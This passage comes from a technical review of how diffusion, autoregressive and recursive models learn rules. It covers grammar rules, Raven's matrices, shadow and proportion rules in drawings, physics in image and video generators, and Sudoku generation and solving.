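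Favero and colleagues also tested rules directly, using strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. For a three-level grammar, a model needed about 4,096 training strings to learn all the rules. With 16,384, it produced mostly valid new strings before it began to copy the training strings. With 256, its output became valid only when it was copied. In a five-level grammar with 1,024 training strings, the model learned the lower levels but never the two deepest, and its output obeyed the deepest rules only once it was copying. Stopping training early would have prevented the copying in that case, but the model would still have broken the deeper rules.

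## Rules that relate the parts of a picture

Many rules about pictures connect one part to another. A shadow must match the position of the sun, and a reflection must match the object in front of the mirror. Researchers have studied such rules by training small models from scratch on symbolic puzzles and on simple drawings with exact proportions. The models learned many of the puzzle rules but got the proportions only roughly right. Image and video generators in 2026 still show a similar gap between following a rule roughly and following it exactly.

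### A Raven's matrix as training data

A Raven's matrix, a common puzzle in intelligence tests, is a 3×3 grid of panels containing simple shapes. All three rows follow the same rule, and the test-taker has to work out the last panel. In 2024, Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky built GenRAVEN, a dataset of these puzzles. Each panel has nine positions, each either empty or holding one object. Three whole numbers give the object's shape (0 to 6), size (0 to 9) and colour (0 to 9). A model therefore works with a 9×9 grid of number triples and doesn't have to recognize shapes from pixels.

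In this example, the rule is that size grows by 2 from one panel to the next.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 objects of size 1 | 5 objects of size 3 | 1 object of size 5 |
| Row 2 | 4 objects of size 4 | 4 objects of size 6 | 3 objects of size 8 |
| Row 3 | 6 objects of size 3 | 1 object of size 5 | ? |

The last panel is correct if all its objects have size 7, whatever their number, shapes, colours and positions. Only the complete rows show which rule applies, because the first two panels of a row can fit more than one. After sizes 1 and 3, the next size could be 5 under the rule used here, or 4 if the third size were the sum of the first two.

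Each of the 40 rules applies a relation to one attribute: shape, size, colour, number or position. The value may stay constant, go up or down by 1 or 2 from one panel to the next, or, in the third panel, be the sum or difference of the first two values. The other relations are the logical operations AND, OR and XOR. Under XOR for shapes, the third panel contains the shapes that occur in exactly one of the first two. If the first panel has circles and triangles and the second has triangles and squares, the third has circles and squares. Wang and colleagues withheld five rules from training and used 4,000 matrices for each of the other 35.

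### Generating whole matrices

The first test was to generate matrices from scratch. A matrix counted as consistent only if one rule held in all three rows. The best diffusion model reached 70.9% consistency. The best autoregressive model, GPT2-M, reached 34.6%, although it had twice as many layers, each twice as wide.

The diffusion models also copied less. One of them, DiT-S, generated 800,000 matrices during training, and no matrix or row matched one in the training set. About a third of its panels did, probably by coincidence, because its output overlapped about as much with a control set of matrices not used in training. GPT2-M copied 4.1% of its matrices and 14.9% of its rows from the training set. After about 250,000 steps, its output began to overlap more with the training set than with the control set.

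Both the diffusion models and the GPT models needed thousands of examples per rule. With 400 per rule, neither could complete panels reliably, and the diffusion models rarely generated consistent matrices. More data helped the diffusion models at both tasks. It also helped the GPT models complete panels, but the matrices they generated from scratch became much less consistent. Wang and colleagues don't explain this drop, but the GPT models trained on less data may have been more consistent because they copied from their training sets.

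Diffusion models rarely produced matrices that followed logical rules such as XOR, which resembles parity, on sets of shapes, sizes or colours. The GPT models failed mostly on rules about number and position, for example when the panels of a row should contain three, four and five objects.

The trained models generated no fully consistent matrices for the five withheld rules, though single rows sometimes followed one of them. This is weak evidence against transfer, because a model that matched its training data perfectly would never generate those matrices either. Completion is a fairer test, since the two finished rows show which rule applies. The diffusion models completed matrices for the withheld rules about as well as chance or better, and at least as well as the GPT models.

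### Why the order reverses for completion

For the completion test, Wang and colleagues removed the last panel from each of 50 new matrices per rule. GPT2-M now did best, completing 62.4% correctly, compared with 45.2% for DiT-S using the better of two sampling methods.

The missing panel comes last in a GPT model's fixed order, so the model completes it as it did in training, with only correct objects before it. When the model generates a whole matrix, it builds on its own output and can't go back to fix a mistake. If GPT2-M got the last panel of each of the three rows right 62.4% of the time, independently, it would get all three right in about 24% of matrices. Its actual rate of 34.6% is somewhat higher, as expected, because the first row may follow any rule and the completion test includes the withheld rules.

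A diffusion model works on all the panels at once and can still change any of them as it removes noise, which helps it make the rows consistent. Completion is harder for it because standard training applies the same amount of noise to every panel. In a completion task, eight panels are known exactly and one is pure noise, a combination that never occurs in training.

Repaint, a common workaround, overwrites the known panels at each step with copies noised to match that step. The early steps therefore rely on very noisy panels, and the method does not sample from exactly the right distribution. DiT-S completed only 26.1% of the matrices with Repaint, compared with 45.2% with the twisted diffusion sampler, which runs many candidates in parallel and favours those that agree with the known panels. The twisted sampler becomes exact as the number of candidates grows. Since the network was the same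 in both cases, a good part of the shortfall came from the sampling method rather than from what the network had learned.

The rules each model completed well also tended to be the ones it generated often. The correlation was 0.84 for DiT-S and 0.59 for GPT2-M, so the two tasks probably depend on much the same knowledge.

### Coarse and fine rules

In GenRAVEN, the researchers rounded the diffusion models' outputs to whole numbers, which removed small errors. Small errors in a drawing's proportions are not corrected this way. To test rough and exact relations separately, Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, trained diffusion models on four types of small drawing. Each type has a coarse rule, which requires a rough relation, and a fine rule, which requires an exact one.

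| Drawing | Coarse rule | Fine rule | Fit to the fine rule ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow are on opposite sides of the pole | Sun, top of the pole and tip of the shadow lie on one line | 0.85 |
| Two rectangles in perspective | The nearer one is taller | The heights have the exact ratio that the distances require | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | The radii differ | One radius is $\sqrt2$ times the other | 0.57 |
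| Two squares | The upper one is smaller | The lower one's side is 1.5 times as long | 0.79 |

In the first task, let the sun be a horizontal distance $l_1$ from the pole and a height $h_1$ above its top, and let the pole have height $h_2$. By similar triangles, the shadow's length must be

$$l_2=\frac{l_1h_2}{h_1}.$$

The sun in the training drawings was always twice as high as the pole, so $h_1=h_2$ and the shadow was exactly as long as the sun's distance from the pole.

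Han and colleagues generated 2,000 drawings per task and measured them with a program. They excluded the 25% to 42% that lacked an element such as the pole or the shadow, and only one of the rest broke its coarse rule. For each fine rule, they plotted one quantity against the one it should match and fitted a straight line. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains, would be 1 if every point lay on the line. It was close to 1 for the training drawings but clearly lower for the generated ones. Only ten of the sun drawings came within 1% of the correct ratio, and none of those was a copy of a training drawing. However, 1% is a strict standard for a picture 32 pixels wide.

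The success on coarse rules is less impressive than it looks. The training drawings were all far from violating the coarse rules, so a model could get a proportion quite wrong and still satisfy a coarse rule, though not a fine one. For example, two circles with random radii would almost always differ in size.

Longer training did not close the gap. In the sun task, $R^2$ rose from 0.19 after 200 passes through the data to 0.85 after 400, but stayed there through 4,000. Ten times as many drawings, networks of up to 130 million parameters and 64×64 images made little difference.

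The Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, can miss such errors completely because it compares only the averages and covariances of image features in real and generated pictures. Han and colleagues give an example in which the real data form two separate clusters and the model produces one broad cloud, yet the FID is zero.

### What the constant-error theorem rests on

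Han and colleagues also argue mathematically that training by denoising leaves a permanent error in fine rules. They divide an image into patches. The first patch is $\zeta u$ and the second is $(1-\zeta)v$, where $u$ and $v$ are fixed perpendicular vectors of length 1 and $\zeta$ is a random number. The hidden rule is that the lengths of the two patches add up to 1.

Given noisy versions $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ of the patches, an ideal denoiser uses both to estimate $\zeta$, so its estimates of the two lengths always add up to 1. The theorem concerns a simpler network with two layers, which estimates the first length as $f(x^{(1)})$ and the second as $g(x^{(2)})$, each from its own patch alone. Apart from a scale factor, the error is

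$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x^{(1)})+g(x^{(2)})-1\right)^2\right].$$

Han and colleagues prove that this error stays above a positive constant wherever training settles, if each patch has many more dimensions than the network has neurons. For a linear network with one neuron per patch, they show that the estimates are wrong on average and also vary randomly.

Noise can change the first patch while the second stays the same. Then $f$ changes and $g$ does not, so their sum can't stay at 1. It could stay at 1 only if both functions were constant.

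This argument depends more on the network's design than on the denoising objective. An ideal denoiser minimizes the same loss and obeys the rule, as the paper's formula for it shows. The networks in the drawing experiments also combine information from different parts of the image, through convolution and attention. A network that treated the patches separately would generate two unrelated lengths, yet the trained models reached an $R^2$ of 0.57 to 0.85. The theorem therefore shows that one kind of network must fail, but it doesn't explain the shortfall in the experiments. The trained models may fall short because fine errors barely affect the loss, since a shadow one pixel too long changes only a few of the 1,024 pixels.

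### Guidance from a classifier

To improve the fine rules, Han and colleagues trained a classifier to tell drawings that obey the fine rule from drawings that obey only the coarse one. They then used it for guidance, adding its gradient to the direction of each denoising step:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\log f(\text{rule obeyed}\mid x_t),$$

where the first term comes from the diffusion model, the second from the classifier $f$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance.

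Guidance raised $R^2$ from 0.57 to 0.67 for the circles and by 0.02 to 0.05 in the other tasks. Using a classifier to discard finished drawings gave similar $R^2$ values and somewhat smaller errors overall. The gains were limited because the classifiers were right only 60% to 80% of the time on new drawings. Someone must also know the fine rule to make the classifier's training examples. Anyone who can state the rule that precisely could instead check the drawings with a program or write the rule into the training loss as a logic penalty.

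### Image and video generators in 2025 and 2026

The distinction between coarse and fine rules still holds for the commercial and open generators that researchers tested up to November 2026. Newer systems get more of the coarse relations right but still do not reliably get exact quantities right. In 2024, large models still made coarse mistakes. Han and colleagues show shadows pointing the wrong way, and a toy lion that faces the camera both in front of the mirror and in its reflection. They picked these failures by hand, so the examples can't be used to estimate an error rate.

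**Light, shadows and refraction.** *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models by having them add a grey sphere to a photograph of a room. It compared the direction of the light on the added sphere with that on a real sphere photographed in the same room. The models' median errors ranged from 11° to 35°. If the light is 45° above the horizon, placing it 11° too high makes a shadow about a third too short, and placing it 11° too low makes the shadow about half too long. Most models still reproduced how the light's direction changes between two places in a room, which suggests that they use the layout of the scene.

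Larger or newer models did not make smaller errors. The most accurate model, FLUX.1 Fill, was released in November 2024 and did slightly better than Google's newer Nano Banana 2. Errors were smallest when the light came from the front and largest, about 42°, when it came from above and behind. Giroux and colleagues note that people often miss lighting errors below about 30° to 40°, so developers who train for attractive pictures have little reason to correct them.

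Adding knowledge of optics helps models draw shadows and refraction. *Embedding Physical Reasoning into Diffusion-Based Shadow Generation Under the Sun and Sky* (2025) reports that explicit physical cues cut the error in the shadow region by 19% to 31% compared with an earlier specialized method. In *Refracting Reality* (2025), standard FLUX models failed to correctly draw the background seen through transparent objects, and a method with the laws of refraction built in did better.

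**Counting.** *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen-Image, when asked for 12 to 30 objects, tended to draw more objects for larger numbers but drew the exact number only 21% of the time. It was right 37% of the time when it arranged the objects in a complete grid and 13% of the time otherwise.

*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on requests for 1 to 100 objects. An exact count scores 1, and the score falls as the relative error grows. All five commercial systems scored below 0.75 for requests of up to 25 objects and no more than 0.16 for requests above 75, though the people counting the objects disagreed a lot on the most crowded pictures. The OpenAI images came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, and Giroux and colleagues tested no OpenAI model, so these results give little evidence about OpenAI's newer image generators.

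Wadhwa and colleagues offer a simple model of why large counts go wrong. Suppose a picture has room for $M$ separate objects and the generator places $n$ objects at random, so that two in the same place merge into one. The expected number of missing objects is then roughly

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

when $n$ is small compared with $M$. With 100 places, a request for 10 objects loses about 0.4 on average, while a request for 50 loses more than 10. A grid keeps objects apart, and grid prompts did best among the layouts that the researchers specified. This may also help explain why the small diffusion model in the parity experiments learned exact counts so easily: it had 36 fixed cells and only one target number to learn.

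**Motion.** In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 for showing the right objects but only 0.69 and 0.68 for physics. *WorldJen* (2026) found that inertia and mechanics were the weakest qualities it measured in six video models. In *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best video model, Seedance 2.5, scored 92 out of 100 for following text prompts and 83 for common-sense behaviour, but 47 for materials and light (including shadows) and 30 for mechanics and conservation laws.

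Part of that gap may come from the scoring. A vision-language model graded common sense and most of the prompt-following, while measurement tools graded most of the physics. When Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model grade the physics too, it gave full marks 74% of the time, and its grades hardly correlated with human ratings. Image similarity can also be misleading. In *RigidBench* (2026), the two Seedance 2.0 models reproduced three-dimensional motion most accurately but had the lowest image similarity of the eight models.

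Falling balls give a more direct measurement. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, gave six video models a picture of a ball in the air and had them generate the fall. The balls did fall, but with an average acceleration of 1.5 to 2.3 m/s² instead of 9.81. Slow-motion footage in the training data could explain this, so the researchers also dropped two balls at once from different heights. A ball takes $t=\sqrt{2h/g}$ to fall from height $h$, and therefore

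$$\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2}=\frac{h_1}{h_2},$$

whatever the strength of gravity, the scale of the picture or the playback speed. The models failed this test as well. In Veo 3's videos, the upper ball took on average 6.7 frames longer than the lower one to cover the same distance, or more than a quarter of a second.

*PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined three older open models and found that asking for a particular strength of gravity did not help. One of them, CogVideoX, often produced a smooth and convincing fall, but the acceleration depended on the random seed, the number that sets the starting noise. For every requested value from 5 to 15 m/s², the acceleration was about 11.4 m/s² with one seed and about 7.1 m/s² with another.

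A small amount of targeted data can reduce such errors. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained a small add-on for one model, Wan 5B, on 100 simulated clips of single falling balls. The average acceleration rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². The add-on also improved videos of two balls and of cubes sliding down slopes, though its training clips included neither. Larger models without such training were no more accurate than smaller ones, so training data may limit accuracy more than network size does.

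## Sudoku learned from solved grids

A completed Sudoku is a 9×9 grid in which every row, every column and every 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. One wrong digit makes the grid invalid, whereas a drawing can get a proportion roughly right. About $6.67\times10^{21}$ grids satisfy the rule, but the probability that a grid of random digits does is only about $3\times10^{-56}$.

Researchers train networks either to generate Sudoku grids or to solve puzzles. Generating means producing any valid grid from nothing, and solving means completing a partly filled one. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution, so solving it is prediction rather than generation. Networks can now do both tasks well, but researchers gave most of them some information about the rule along with the solved grids.

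### Generating grids from noise

Drozdova (2026), in *Can Continuous-Time Diffusion Models Generate and Solve Globally Constrained Discrete Problems?*, tested whether ordinary diffusion models can generate valid grids. The models represent each cell by nine numbers, one for each digit, so a grid becomes a list of 729 numbers. Drozdova trained small transformers, with about 3.3 million parameters each, to remove noise from these lists. A program then fills each cell with the digit that has the highest number. This format allows the same digit to appear more than once in the same row.

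The share of valid grids depended heavily on the sampler, the procedure that turns the network's estimates into a grid.

| Sampler | Noise schedule | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Linear | 0.03% to 0.35% |
| Stochastic, best version | Linear | 13.3% |
| Deterministic | Cosine | 0.15% |
| Stochastic, best version | Cosine | 26.4% |
| DDIM | Cosine | 78.8% |
| DDPM | Cosine | 83.6% |

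The schedule sets how quickly the sampler replaces noise with data. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the result. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so it can move from a wrong arrangement to a different one. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model) is a standard stochastic method that moves through a fixed series of noise levels, and DDIM is a version that adds no fresh noise.

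All the samplers with the cosine schedule used the same trained network, so the gap between 0.15% and 83.6% comes from the sampling procedure. A low validity rate can therefore understate what a network has learned. DDPM and DDIM took 400 steps and the others 200, which may explain part of the gap. Drozdova suggests that the other samplers only approximate a continuous path, so small errors accumulate and move the sample away from the valid grids.

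The DDIM result also depended on dropout, which adds randomness by switching off a small random part of the network. When Drozdova turned dropout off, all 25,000 DDIM samples were the same valid grid. Like the toy model that always produced 321, DDIM then had perfect validity and almost no coverage. DDPM without dropout produced 21,350 valid grids out of 25,000, all different from one another. It therefore did not collapse onto one grid, but its grids could still be copies of training grids.

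### Steering a model toward valid grids

In *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, McDonald and Bartlett (2026) trained a diffusion model on 10 million grids, of which only 5% were valid. In the invalid grids, most rows contained each digit once, but the program that generated these grids ignored the columns and boxes. Each grid came with a one-bit label $r$, equal to +1 if the grid was valid and −1 if not. The model learned the joint distribution $\pi$ of grids and labels.

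To get valid grids, the sampler favours those with $r=+1$:

$$\pi_\tau(x)\propto \pi(x)\,e^{\tau r(x)}.$$

This multiplies the odds of a valid grid by $e^{2\tau}$. The starting odds are 0.05 to 0.95, so at $\tau=3$ they become about 21 to 1. A perfect model would therefore produce valid grids 95.5% of the time. The trained model produced 869 valid grids out of 1,000.

Classifier guidance, as in the experiments on shadows and circles, adds a correction to the denoiser's output. McDonald and Bartlett instead change its input. They write each grid as a string $x$ of bits equal to +1 or −1, with the label as the last bit. A noisy version is $y=tx+\sqrt{t}\,\epsilon$, where $t$ here grows as the noise fades. The probability that $y$ came from a particular $x$ is proportional to

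$$\pi(x)\exp\!\left(\langle y,x\rangle-\tfrac{t}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2\right).$$

All strings of ±1 bits have the same length $\lVert x\rVert$, so the second term drops out, and multiplying by $e^{\tau r}$ has exactly the same effect as adding $\tau$ to the last coordinate of $y$. A perfect denoiser would need no other change. A trained network rarely receives such uneven inputs, so McDonald and Bartlett scaled up some coordinates and set others to zero during training.

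The model was overconfident about its own output, setting its validity bit to +1 about 8 to 12 percentage points more often than its grids were valid. Many of the invalid grids were close to valid. Another version of the sampler got only about 60% of grids right, but 90% of its samples were within 10 bits, out of 324, of a valid grid.

### Testing for copies

None of the 1,000 generated grids matched a training grid. To check for partial copying, McDonald and Bartlett ran a nearest-neighbour test. They split the 500,883 valid training grids at random into a reference half and a held-out half. For each valid generated grid, they found the most similar reference grid and counted the cells that differed. They did the same for 869 grids from the held-out half. The model had trained on those too, but they were chosen independently of the reference half, so their distances show how close separate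 grids come by chance.

If the model had copied large pieces of its training grids, its output would be closer to the reference half than the held-out grids are. The two sets of distances were almost identical, and even the closest generated grid differed from its nearest reference grid in 39 of the 81 cells. The test could miss a copied grid with its digits renamed, since renaming keeps the grid valid but can change every cell. Still, there is little reason to expect copying, because each valid grid appeared only about 147 times in training, whereas the main diffusion model in the parity experiments needed thousands of passes before it began to copy.

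Smaller grids allow more exact checks. There are 28,200,960 valid 6×6 grids, and the training set for that size contained 0.88% of them. The model generated 917 valid grids, 10 of which matched training grids. A perfect sampler would have matched about 8 by chance. There are only 288 valid 4×4 grids, so McDonald and Bartlett could measure coverage directly. In 3,000 valid samples, the model produced 287 of the 288, but some appeared clearly more often than others. One appeared 25 times, when the expected count was 10. A sampler that used the exact denoiser produced every grid between 4 and 21 times.

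### Solving by repeated generation

A generator can also solve puzzles if the sampler keeps resetting the given cells. Drozdova first reset them to copies noised to match the current step, as Repaint does, and later to the exact digits. A program then checked the finished grids, and if none was valid, the generator sampled again. This solved all 2,280 hard puzzles in the test. With DDPM, it took an average of 3.5 batches of 512 attempts per puzzle, or about 1.8 million runs of the network. An ordinary Sudoku program is far faster. The checking program also has the Sudoku rules built in, so the experiment shows that the network gives correct solutions some probability and the program picks them out from the samples.

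Generation and solving worked best with different settings. The cosine schedule doubled the share of valid grids for stochastic samplers, but the linear schedule did much better for solving. The share of valid grids a model generates from a blank start is therefore a poor predictor of how well it completes a given puzzle.

The sampler in McDonald and Bartlett's model favours grids that keep the clues but doesn't guarantee that they will. Given 11 cells from a valid grid, the model kept all of them 92% of the time, and 80% of its grids both kept the clues and were valid. With 41 given cells, that figure rose to 98.5%. These tests are easier than proper puzzles, because 11 clues always leave many possible solutions and any of them counted.

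### Easy and hard cells

An autoregressive model gets one attempt at each cell, so the order in which it fills them matters. A 4×4 puzzle with the digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes shows why.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **A** | | **B** | 4 |
| Row 2 | | | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | | | |
| Row 4 | | 3 | | |

Cell B is easy because its box already contains 1, 2 and 4, so it must be 3. Cell A is harder because its row rules out 4 and its column rules out 2, which leaves 1 and 3. Once B contains 3, A can only be 1.

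A model that fills the grid from the top left has to start with A, so to get A right reliably, it must first work out B internally. In a 9×9 puzzle, the first empty cell may depend on a long chain of such steps, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to carry them out. A model that fills B first can read the 3 from its own output and use it to work out A.

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, measured how much the order of cells in the training sequences matters. They trained a 42-million-parameter transformer on 1.8 million solved puzzles. The model reads and writes each cell as three tokens (row, column and digit), so it can choose which cell to fill next. They kept the puzzles the same and changed only the cell order.

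| Order of cells in training | Empty cells filled correctly | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| Order in which a solver filled them | 94.23% | 87.18% |
| Solver's order, with beam search | 98.03% | 94.21% |

The solver applies seven techniques people use, starting with the simplest. Two fill in a digit, and the other five rule digits out. The training sequences contained only the filled cells, not which digits the solver had ruled out or why. During the test, the model had to choose the order in which to fill the cells. Beam search let it keep five partial solutions at a time and return the most probable one.

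The model's errors were strongly clustered in certain puzzles. It solved 87% of puzzles, whereas a model with the same 94.23% accuracy per cell but independent errors would have solved only about 5% of puzzles with 50 empty cells.

Most of the mistakes came from choosing the wrong cell. When the solver supplied the next cell to fill, the model got 99.02% of digits right. The same hints raised the model trained on random order only slightly, to 54.57%. That model had trained on cells at every level of difficulty and had not learned even the easy ones well. The first model thus learned from the order of its training data both which cell to fill next and how to find the right digit for it.

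Shah and colleagues also tested two general language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 3,000 puzzles, giving them four solved examples with each puzzle. Neither model solved any of them. Both predate the language models that reason at length before answering, so the result is only of historical interest.

### Candidate digits in the output

People who solve Sudokus often note the digits that are still possible in each empty cell. Shah and colleagues checked whether their model's output contains the same information. They stopped partway through a puzzle and made the model predict a digit for every empty cell, including those it wouldn't have filled next. If the solver still allowed three digits in a cell, for example, they counted how many of the model's three most probable digits were on the solver's list.

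The overlap was 93% when 35 cells were filled and rose to 99% at 75 cells. The candidates came directly from the model's output scores. In many studies of this kind, researchers instead train a second, small network (a probe) to extract information from the first, which makes it unclear which network computed that information.

The model's training rewarded it only for the correct digit. It probably ranked the other candidates highly because it spread its probability over the digits it couldn't rule out. The test is limited because the solver supplied the number of candidates and the average covers only puzzles the model went on to solve. A model that ruled out only the digits already in a cell's row, column and box would also overlap a good deal with the solver's list. The result supports the claim that the model tracks possible digits, but it is weaker evidence that the model has learned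 the solver's more advanced techniques.

### Finding the order without a solver

A masked diffusion model can fill cells in any order, because it learns to predict hidden cells from whatever is visible. For a sequence of $L$ cells, an autoregressive model with a fixed order learns $L$ prediction problems, one for each position. The number of problems a masked diffusion model has to learn grows exponentially with $L$, since any set of cells may be hidden. Assuming a standard conjecture from statistical physics, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) proved in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* that, for certain simple distributions, hiding tokens at random often leaves a prediction problem that no efficient algorithm can solve.

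A perfect model would not be affected by the order. For any order $\sigma$ of the cells, the rules of probability give

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p\big(x_{\sigma(i)}\mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(i-1)}\big),$$

so every order leads to the same distribution. Real models are better at some of the predictions than at others, and a good order avoids the ones they get wrong.

Kim and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on Shah and colleagues' puzzles, without the solver's order. They compared three ways of choosing which cells to fill next.

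| Choice of the next cells | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 6.88% |
| Highest probability for the top digit | 18.51% |
| Largest margin between the top two digits | 89.49% |

The two confidence rules differ when a cell has two strong candidates. Suppose the model gives the top two digits probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 in one cell, and 0.45 and 0.11 in another. The first rule picks the first cell, even though its top two digits are almost equally likely. The margin rule picks the second cell, where one digit is much more likely than any other.

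The network was the same in all three cases, so it already had most of the knowledge it needed to solve the puzzles when it scored 6.88%. Its best result is slightly above the 87.18% of the larger autoregressive model trained on the solver's order, although beam search raised that model's score to 94.21%. The solver still had some influence, because the training set contained only puzzles that its seven techniques could finish.

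### Learned orders

Two groups in 2026 trained a small second network to choose the next cell. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Thoughts*, kept a masked diffusion model with a billion parameters fixed and scored each order by the probability that the model gave to the correct digits along the way:

$$R(x,\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\big(x_{\sigma(i)}\mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(i-1)}\big).$$

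In the 4×4 example, suppose a model gives the correct digit in B a probability of 0.99 at any time, and the correct digit in A a probability of 0.5 before B is filled and 0.99 afterwards. Filling A first scores $\ln 0.5+\ln 0.99\approx-0.70$, and filling B first scores $2\ln 0.99\approx-0.02$. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring choices more likely, so the second network learns to fill B first. The score covers the whole path, so it can reward filling a cell that is not the easiest but makes later cells easier.

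The diffusion model solved 91.8% of puzzles with the learned order, 82.0% with the best simple rule, 76.6% with an order based on human solving techniques, and 62.7% with a random order. After Xu and colleagues trained the model further on each of the learned and human orders, it solved 97.5% with the learned order and 97.8% with the human one. The human order therefore did worse at first because the model had not been trained on it. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that hints about the solver's order did little for a model that had not been trained on that order.

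Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion*, used a simpler method, training the second network to pick the cell that the first is most likely to fill correctly at each step. With a model of 6 million parameters, this solved 93.75% of puzzles, compared with 91.53% for the margin rule and 7.33% for a random order. They also used the solutions to test an order that always picks the cell where the model gives the correct digit the highest probability, and this solved every puzzle. Each puzzle therefore had an order in which the model made no mistakes, though finding that order without the solution may be as hard as solving the puzzle.

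The margin rule's large advantage over the probability rule did not carry over to Xu and colleagues' experiments, where the margin rule scored 80.0% and the probability rule scored 82.0%. Their model was much larger, worked on a different set of puzzles and filled one cell at a time. Because of such differences, percentages from separate papers don't show which method is best.

### Small recursive networks

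A recursive network can revise any cell, whereas autoregressive and masked diffusion models usually keep a digit once they have written it. The network stores a draft of the whole solution along with some working numbers, and repeatedly applies the same few layers to update both. Reusing the layers lets it do a long computation with very few parameters.

Sapient Intelligence's Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025) solved 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, after training on only 1,000 of them. *Less is more* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reduced the design to a single tiny network and raised the score to 87.4%. Later recursive networks have scored above 99%.

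High scores don't show how the networks reach their answers. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and concluded that it mostly guesses. The network's draft solution stayed wrong for a number of steps and then became correct all at once. Sometimes the network got stuck on a wrong solution. It could also fail on a puzzle with a single empty cell. Ren and Liu raised its score to 96.9% by giving it more varied training data and many attempts at each puzzle.

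The failure on nearly complete grids is good evidence that this network had not learned the rule as a general procedure. Such grids are unlike the hard puzzles it trained on, and the network failed to transfer what it had learned to them. The other two observations are less conclusive because conventional Sudoku programs also guess and may stay on a wrong path for some time, although they can detect a contradiction and go back.

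### What the networks were told about the rule

Systems described as learning Sudoku from solved grids had very different amounts of help. The table lists the knowledge of the rules that each system received in addition to correct solutions.

| System | Task | Knowledge supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Drozdova | Generation and solving | The row, column and box of every cell; a checker when solving |
| McDonald and Bartlett | Generation and completion | A validity label on every grid; invalid examples with mostly correct rows; one token per row |
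| Shah and colleagues | Solving | The order in which a solver filled the cells; puzzles chosen by that solver |
| Kim and colleagues | Solving | Puzzles chosen by the same solver |
| Xu and colleagues | Solving | No explicit rule; the order comes from the model's own probabilities on solved grids |
| Mohamud and colleagues | Solving | No explicit rule; the order comes from the model's own errors on solved grids |
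| Jolicoeur-Martineau | Solving | Shuffled versions of each puzzle that preserve the rule |

The Sudoku rule defines groups of cells and requires the digits within each group to differ. Drozdova supplied most of the information about the groups. The network adds three learned vectors to each cell, for its row, column and box, so it can easily find the cells that share a group. It still had to learn from the grids that those cells contain different digits. In the parity experiments, by contrast, the models had to find the groups themselves.

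An incidental result from Shah and colleagues suggests that this kind of help matters. Their tokens give the row and column of each cell but not its box, and their model most often overlooked easy cells whose values followed from the box rule. They suggest that the input format caused this, but they did not test a version with box numbers.

Data augmentation supplies knowledge less visibly. Renaming the digits of a valid grid, swapping two rows that pass through the same boxes, or turning columns into rows produces another valid grid. Sudoku has about 1.2 trillion such transformations. Jolicoeur-Martineau's network trained on about 1,000 shuffled versions of each of 1,000 puzzles. Whoever writes the shuffling program has to know that the digits are interchangeable and which rows can be swapped. Because rows can move freely only within the same band of boxes, the shuffled data also contain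 information about where the boxes are.

Knowledge can even enter through the noise. Jutras-Dubé, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sticky Jump Diffusions*, developed a diffusion model in which each cell degrades toward a blend of other cells' values. If $E(a_j)$ is the vector for the digit in cell $j$, the centre of the noise for cell $i$ is proportional to

$$\mu_i=\sum_{j}W_{ij}\,E(a_j).$$

For Sudoku, the weights $W_{ij}$ reflect which cells share a row, column or box, so a partly degraded cell still carries some information about its neighbours. A model trained with this noise completed more boards correctly than the same kind of model trained with ordinary noise, which degrades each cell based only on its own digit. The training process therefore contains a Sudoku rule, although the architecture and the loss do not.

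The most direct approach is to build the rows, columns and boxes into the network. The recurrent relational network of Palm and colleagues (2018) passes messages between cells that share a row, column or box, and it solved 96.6% of a set of 18,000 puzzles. Shah and colleagues' model had no such connections but did almost as well after training on the solver's order, solving 95.43% of the same set with beam search.

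### Harder puzzles and larger grids

Kim and colleagues tested transfer to harder puzzles of the same size, using those that Shah and colleagues had left out because the seven techniques could not finish them. Solving these requires a technique that never occurred in training, or guessing and backtracking. The masked diffusion model with the margin rule solved 49.88% of them, down from 89.49% on ordinary puzzles. The autoregressive model trained on the solver's order fell further, from 87.18% to 32.57%. Both models had learned something that works beyond the solver's techniques, and the diffusion model did better even though it was never trained on the solver's order. Kim and colleagues think this is because it trained on many more kinds of prediction problem.

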